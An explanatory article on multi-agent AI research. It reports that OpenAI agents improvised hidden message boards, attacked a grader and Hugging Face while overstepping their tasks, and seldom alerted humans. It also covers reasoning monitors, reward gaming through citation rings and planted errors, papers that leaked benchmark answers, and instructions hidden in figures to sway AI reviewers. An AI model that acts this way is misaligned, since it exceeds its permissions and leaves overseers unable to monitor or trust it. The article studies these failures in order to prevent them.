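Noam Brown discussed the incident in his September interview with Patel. In the Chinese version published by 许, he says that OpenAI was evaluating the agents separately. He suspects that the models had met other agents only in highly cooperative settings during training, and that this training transferred to the evaluation.

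According to OpenAI's report, the company trains its leading models to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent launch a small number of subagents and exchange information with them. In rare cases, agents began to improvise communication channels on training tasks where the tool was switched off. One agent would write a note to itself on a shared system, and another would find it and infer that it was not alone. OpenAI believes this began as generalisation from the official tool.

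Training then rewarded this cooperation. In one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the intrusion, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That model had also been in training while the May board existed, so the July group's behaviour reflects both transfer and direct practice. The first notes in May are cleaner evidence of transfer, though there were far fewer of them.

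The agents' cooperation is the best argument for Brown's view. Each agent had its own task and score, but unlike the individually rewarded agents in Jha and colleagues' private-number task, OpenAI's agents shared tools and findings freely. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would inform the others. A habit learned under cooperative rewards would explain this more readily than rewards for solving one's own task.

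But the sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of these agents thought the grader would disqualify them anyway, and other agents pressed them to volunteer. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

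### Persistence and likeness

Persistence could also explain this behavior, without any habit of cooperating. Training had rewarded the research model for persistence, and some training tasks were impossible as set. An agent that never gives up and can't solve its task will try anything within reach, including turning to other agents. The agent that wrote the first note in May was still working on a task it couldn't solve.

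The July data fit this well. The cybersecurity test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% joined the board.

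The agents' stated reasons also fit the persistence explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, but only 21 as mentioning helping their peers. The researchers didn't check these labels in detail. Persistence explains well why agents looked for a channel and attacked Hugging Face, but not why they spent effort on other agents' problems.

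The remaining explanation is that the agents were copies. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies tend to notice the same opportunities and understand each other's shorthand. On 8 July, agents set up two message boards a few hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. The shared mistake about the grader is consistent with this explanation too, since agents that reason alike are less likely to catch each other's errors.

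Similar agents can coordinate more easily, but they won't necessarily share information, because copies of an agent that hoards information would all hoard it. The agents also didn't always trust messages that seemed to come from their peers. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages.

The three explanations mostly cover different steps. Agents could have looked for help because their tasks were impossible, found the board easy to use because they were alike, and answered strangers' requests because they had been trained to cooperate. If so, a developer would want to know how much each factor contributed.

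### A comparison that would separate them

A developer could train four versions of one model, each with the same amount of computing power. Two would practise in teams, and one of those two and one of the other two would meet impossible tasks. None of them could earn reward through an improvised channel, because that would teach the behaviour directly.

Each version would then work alone on a task in a sealed simulation that contained a harmless noticeboard. The experimenters would write the other agents' messages in advance. This matters because the July agents read and copied one another, so their 1,200 decisions are nowhere near 1,200 independent observations. In a second stage, the agents would meet live partners, either copies of themselves or models from another developer. The explanations predict different results:

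| Change | If cooperative training matters | If persistence matters | If likeness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team practice in training | Agents give less help | Little change | Little change |
| No impossible tasks in training | Little change | Fewer agents look for a channel | Little change |
| Partners from another developer | Agents still offer help | Little change | Coordination becomes slower and worse |

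The best test of whether an agent has a cooperative habit or is only persistent would be to show it a stranger's request for help just after it had solved its own task. An agent that was only persistent would submit its answer and leave, while a cooperative one would use some of its remaining budget to help.

OpenAI could run a rougher version by comparing saved copies of the research model from before and after its team training. That would be difficult at present because the company has moved those copies into restricted storage. It told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't query the model either.

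### One alignment problem or a thousand

Brown argues against training agents to cooperate less readily, though his explanation of the cause might suggest doing so. In his view, the alternative to cooperative training is to train agents as rivals, which would teach them to deceive one another. Cooperative training at least turns a thousand alignment problems into one, where alignment means getting a model's goals to match what its developers want. He attributes the problem to the model's values rather than to the use of many agents.

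Suppose training gives an agent bad goals 1% of the time. If a thousand agents formed their goals independently, ten would be bad on average, and the chance of having none would be 0.004%. If all thousand shared one set of goals, there would be a 99% chance that they were all good and a 1% chance that they were all bad. The expected number of bad agents is ten in both cases, but in the second the developer has only one set of goals to check.

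The objection is that nobody in the second group would raise the alarm about a wrong goal, because everyone shares it, and skill at teamwork makes the group better at pursuing it. In the first group, 990 agents could expose the other ten. The July attack looked much more like the second case. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to what others were doing. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

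The agents also sometimes restrained each other. One asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent complied. But it had not asked anyone at OpenAI for permission. Brown's argument holds only if developers can reliably check the agents' common goals, which OpenAI had not done in July.

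Rivalry may also be less harmful than Brown suggests. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (2025), he presented a case for it on behalf of the researcher Stephen McAleer, who proposed having powerful agents compete to produce and detect deception. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Harmful outputs fell by 95%, while refusals rose by 5%. Competition can therefore produce a safer model, at least when the developer keeps the defender, but this doesn't show that members of a research team would still share their results after being trained to distrust one another.

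Brown acknowledges that people inside OpenAI still disagree about this. As a middle ground between full cooperation and rivalry, agents could learn to work closely with partners the developer has assigned and to be cautious when a message comes from anywhere else.

### Changes to training and two pauses

In its August report, OpenAI promises more multi-agent training and testing so that agents resist manipulation through unverified channels. It will also use other reward models to penalise unsafe behaviour across its reinforcement learning, and it is setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run. The plan doesn't include ending cooperative training. It also doesn't commit OpenAI to removing every impossible task, which the company says is difficult in training runs of this size.

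Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning during the training and evaluation of leading models, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The July agents' reasoning was easy to monitor because they wrote openly about cheating. Brown warns that this may not last, since every intervention based on a model's reasoning puts some pressure on the model to hide it.

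On 25 July, OpenAI also halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. This pause must have been short or partial, because the model that later solved Navier–Stokes was in training by 28 August.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced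 security, no internet access* reports that frontier training now takes place without internet access. Before restarting, the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those models managed, among other things, to communicate across isolated tasks.

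## A research community of 936 AI agents

In another experiment, in the second half of 2026, 936 AI agents spent twelve weeks doing research with a shared preprint server and chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. People set up these tools for them, whereas the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had to improvise their message boards. Nobody trained a model on the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether training on this work would make a research community better. It does show what results such a community produces, and a developer who wanted to reward joint discovery would have to choose which of them to reward.

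Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing scientific papers, led the study, *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to Torres's *No. 036* (2026), they published it on 19 November with 41 co-authors. Schmidgall had already tried a preprint server for laboratories of agents in *AgentRxiv* (2025).

### What people supplied and what the agents did

The community began in mid-August with one laboratory, then grew to five and finally to 35. Each laboratory had human operators, who set up the hardware and set the budget and research topics. They weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

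The agents read the literature, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and published the results. *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026) describes their research, which ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the experiments were small enough for other agents to check by running the code.

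Agents also opened 229 chat rooms and exchanged about 9,500 messages in them, or about ten per agent over twelve weeks. The Navier–Stokes agents, by comparison, sent roughly 270 each in 88 hours. The community had no common problem to solve, and its members worked together less closely than a team would.

Every study came with its code and raw data. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files that contained them, so a reader could trace a reported accuracy of 64.6% to a particular run. Readers can easily catch invented numbers this way, but not badly designed experiments, because the wrong numbers they produce still match the output files.

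### Checks that ran the code

Some good scientific habits appeared without anyone imposing them. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited the two equally often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

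In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. The *Journal of Agent Research* handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of what it revealed about reviewing came from an accident. The referees stopped working when their computing credit ran out, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

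- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

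The journal's ordinary referees, who read only the text of a paper, were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An author therefore had almost nothing to gain from correcting a draft.

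A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data to see which ones overturned the paper's headline conclusion. Major criticisms did so in 77 of 156 cases (49%) and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%). This suggests that the referees had some ability to tell which criticisms were serious.

The agents were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, and an agent tests the old and new versions on 100 questions each. The standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the test will usually miss the improvement. If the agent then concludes that the method has no effect, it is wrong even though its numbers are correct. In another case, agents plotted thousands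 of error messages from an overloaded service as if they showed a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Few new ideas, and how the researchers judged novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than human research but contained far fewer novel concepts. Ahmad and colleagues based this conclusion on two comparisons, one of which suggests a considerably larger gap than the other.

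In one, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. Differences are in points on a ten-point scale:

| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

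The gap in novelty is small. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human preprints, so the way the first laboratory organised its work seems to have mattered more than the fact that agents did it.

The ratings may also be unreliable, because the Gemini judges read only text. Ahmad and colleagues tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges elsewhere in the project, and Maier reports that all 21 failed a simple check against text with scrambled words.

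The other comparison didn't depend on a general impression of novelty. It took the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new things without erasing old ones. Ahmad and colleagues set 125 agent studies against 166 human papers from leading conferences and recorded what each contributed:

| Contribution | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
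| A new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 90% | 20% |
| A fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a fault in a test they had built themselves and did no further work. When agents and people studied the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the conferences had already rejected the weaker human papers. Suppose they accepted one submission in four. If they had chosen a quarter of the 125 agent studies with perfect accuracy, about 80% of the chosen studies could have introduced something new, close to the 90% of human papers that did. But at most about 44% could have included a successful fix, compared with 76% of the human papers. Selection may explain much of the gap in new concepts,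 but it can't explain why so few agents solved the problems they found.

Incentives may be part of the reason, because an agent that earns full credit for a negative result can publish as soon as it has shown that something fails, and finding a remedy takes much longer. The agents also built little on one another's results. Chains of citations, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than chance would produce.

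Run-time communities can find new results when someone gives them a problem with a clear measure of progress. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents from different model families choose their own directions and share a literature without a coordinator. Across 12 construction problems and two case studies, the agents obtained results new to the published literature on five problems. These include a larger lower bound for a problem of Paul Erdős and new arrangements of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The agents also proved theorems about why some of their constructions work. Progress is easier to measure in this kind of mathematics than in continual learning, because a program can compare a construction with the best one known.

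### Why agents crowd around a leader

When Ahmad and colleagues showed agents each other's scores in controlled trials, the agents gathered around an early leader and explored less. *SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in CORAL, a system in which several coding agents share notes through common files. Once one agent finds a better solution, the others tend to drop their own ideas and refine it.

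SwarmResearch, published in July 2026, limits what each agent can see. An orchestrator called the Shepherd reads a summary and score for every attempt. The subagents, called Search Agents, see the solution they start from and a short record of the attempts that led to it. For each new Search Agent, the Shepherd makes three choices:

1. It picks the solution to extend, which may be the original one, a promising later one or a combination.
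2. It decides whether the agent starts with a fresh context, which suits new approaches, or inherits the previous agent's conversation, which suits refinement.
3. It writes a prompt, for example one listing approaches that other agents have already tried.

Unlike Moonshot's orchestrator, the Shepherd doesn't divide the problem into parts. Virk and colleagues also stopped it from suggesting specific ideas, because the whole swarm could otherwise get stuck on its suggestions.

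They tested the system on 15 tasks with no known best answer, drawn from mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. They compared it with CORAL and with EvoX, which improves programs through a form of artificial evolution.

| Compared with | SwarmResearch better | Equal | SwarmResearch worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 10 | 2 | 3 |

SwarmResearch and CORAL each had $50 per task, while EvoX used $23.50 on average, so the comparison with CORAL is more informative, though less certain. Each system attempted each task once, and several of the differences on the mathematics tasks were small. If SwarmResearch and CORAL were equally good, one or the other would win at least ten of the 13 tasks that did not end in a tie about 9% of the time.

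The difference is clearer in a longer example, where the systems had to speed up a language model's text generation with a method that uses little compute to guess the text and then checks the guesses. After about 11 hours, SwarmResearch's best program ran 4.58 times as fast as the ordinary method. CORAL reached 2.26 times, and a single agent reached 1.80 times after about 12 hours.

In a separate experiment, Virk and colleagues tested the Shepherd's choice of starting solution on its own. The orchestrator could only choose which solution to extend, with a budget of 60 attempts. They compared it with five fixed arrangements, from five agents working for 12 rounds to 30 agents working for two. Averaged over three runs, the orchestrator beat the best of these on four of five tasks. But it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the workers ran on MiniMax-M2.5, which struggled to make the choices itself.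 A strong model that only picks starting points can evidently help weaker ones. Nobody has trained a model for this role, although it would suit reinforcement learning better than most parts of research, since the orchestrator picks from a short list and software can score the result.

### Two large searches in biology

More agents can also widen a search by reading more. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced such a project in October 2026 with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the American institute Scripps Research. Scientists had already disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. A run-time team of 1,946 agents using OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind then spent 32 minutes connecting the measurements with published research.

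Some agents analysed how cells had responded, others searched the literature, and the system combined their findings into a map of genes, responses and possible mechanisms. One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare brain disease called Perry syndrome. When it was disrupted, genes that make cholesterol were more active, which suggests that cholesterol transport may play a role in the disease. This is still a hypothesis for laboratory tests (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*, 2026).

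Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one report by the team and one by a single agent, without knowing which system had written which. In 60 judgements, they preferred the team's report 45 times, the single agent's ten times, and neither five times, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). On the largest job, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent 11. If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 agent-hours, which would take one agent 43 days. The published comparison doesn't show what a single agent would write with that much time.

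The experts considered novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and whether an idea deserved follow-up, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026). An explanation can meet all these criteria and still be false. A model trained on such preferences might learn that long lists of references impress reviewers, even if the sources don't support the argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown. It also reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and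 thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them.

For training, the amount of guidance matters as much as who deserves the credit. If a person tells the agents where to look and they find something, rewarding the discovery reinforces whatever the agents happened to do, even though the person made the decisive choice. Ahmad and colleagues published their project's chat logs and reviews along with the papers, which made the role of guidance easier to investigate.

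### Signals that could become rewards

A developer could reward a research community for replication, corrections, novelty or later use of its work. Agents can score well on any of these without discovering anything, though all four seem like reasonable descriptions of good science.

A replication reward could give a study a point when another agent reproduces its main number from the saved files. The community's own audits reproduced every claim they tested, so every audited study would have earned the point, and identical scores provide no training signal for GRPO. Rerunning faulty code also reproduces the fault, so the script that replaced failures with correct answers would have passed every time. A stricter rule could require another agent to rewrite the experiment from its description or use new data, but agents could still collect the reward by choosing questions whose answers they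 already knew.

**Corrections.** If each public correction earned a point, an agent could outscore one that was right from the start by posting a false claim and correcting it an hour later. Errors must therefore lose the author points, but fewer if the author corrects them. Suppose an author loses 1 point for an error that somebody else finds and 0.2 points for a self-corrected one. Authors then do better on average by correcting an error whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. The reviewer who finds an error should earn no more than the author loses, since two cooperating agents could otherwise plant errors for each other and gain points from each one.

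**Later use.** Citations are the easiest measure of whether other agents used a study. Consider four agents, A to D, each with one study. A has produced a dataset that B and C genuinely use, so A has two citations and the others have none. GRPO's formula then gives A an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. But B, C and D can also cite one another for no reason:

| What the agents do | A's citations | Citations each for B, C and D | A's advantage | Advantage for B, C and D |
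|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only work they used | 2 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| B, C and D also cite one another | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D cite only one another | 0 | 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The exchange first removes A's reward for useful work. If B and C then stop crediting the dataset, training discourages A from sharing. The three agents wouldn't need a secret agreement, because copies of one model could all learn the same habit of citing their neighbours. Comparing whole communities instead of individual agents, as Jha and colleagues did with teams, doesn't help either, because the community that adds the most citations would win.

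Honest citations are a poor reward too, because they depend heavily on a study's age. Suppose studies appear one at a time and each cites five earlier ones at random. The study in position i out of N would receive about 5 × ln(N ÷ i) citations on average. With 936 studies, the 94th would average about 11.5 citations and the 842nd about 0.5, although no study is better than any other. Anyone using citations as a reward would have to compare studies of the same age, and wait to reward the newest ones until later studies had time to cite them.

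A more reliable way to measure an earlier study's contribution would be to rerun a later study without the earlier one's data or code and compare the results. This is a difference reward, applied to papers instead of agents. It gives no credit for empty citations, but it requires a rerun for every link between two studies. If each of the 936 studies depended on five others, that would mean 4,680 reruns. Agents could also exploit this measure by splitting one useful tool into five studies that work only together, so that each earns full credit.

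**Novelty scores.** A judge that reads text may reward an old idea that has been given a new name. Ahmad and colleagues counted renamed concepts separately for this reason, but a judge can recognize them only if it knows the earlier literature well. Authors can also target the judge directly, and Torres describes instructions hidden in the figures of published papers that tell AI reviewers to be positive. A detailed rubric would help with some of these problems, but it would have the same weaknesses as rubrics for other long tasks.

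A safer approach is to measure what a new idea achieves. *Scientist World* (2026) uses real experiments to score an agent by how much its method improves on the one human researchers developed. Renaming a method or citing friends wouldn't raise that score. Agents could still tune their method to the test, so the final score would need to come from data they had never seen. A larger limitation is that the measure works only where people have already posed the problem and produced a method to beat. It would reward successful fixes, which were rare among the 936 agents, but not the discovery of worthwhile research questions.

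Combining signals would close some loopholes. A study could earn credit for being used in a later study only if the later one improved results on an outside benchmark that neither author controlled. Agents would then earn nothing by exchanging citations or by splitting a tool into pieces to support worthless papers. Splitting a tool that supported a good paper would still earn extra credit, so the trainer would also have to divide a fixed amount of credit among everything the paper used.

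### Which part could be trained first

Time is a more immediate obstacle than gaming. If each episode were a full twelve-week run of the community, the 200 updates that MARSHAL's small models received would take 46 years, even if all the runs for each update happened at once. An agent that shared a useful dataset in the second week would also get no feedback on whether it had helped until ten weeks later.

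Reviewing is much easier to turn into short episodes. A trainer could take a working study, insert a known fault such as a leaked answer key, and give a reviewer either the broken or the intact version along with the code. The reviewer would earn 1 point for finding the fault in the broken version and lose 1 point for reporting it in the intact one. An agent that objected to everything would average zero if half the studies were intact. The journal's text-only referees would have scored only slightly better, with 11 correct objections and 10 mistaken ones in 32 reviews, or 0.03 points per review.

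If an episode lasted 15 minutes, about the time the agent editor needed for its three submissions, 200 rounds would take 50 hours plus the time for updates. Using reviewers from several model families would make shared blind spots easier to notice. MoltJournal, which Torres describes, already has some of these features. Founded by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, it draws its review panels from different model families where it can, and agents must write adequate reviews to earn the right to publish. But an editor decides what counts as adequate, so agents could learn to write the least demanding review that passes. Planted faults would let the editor check reviews against known errors, at least of the kinds somebody has thought to plant.
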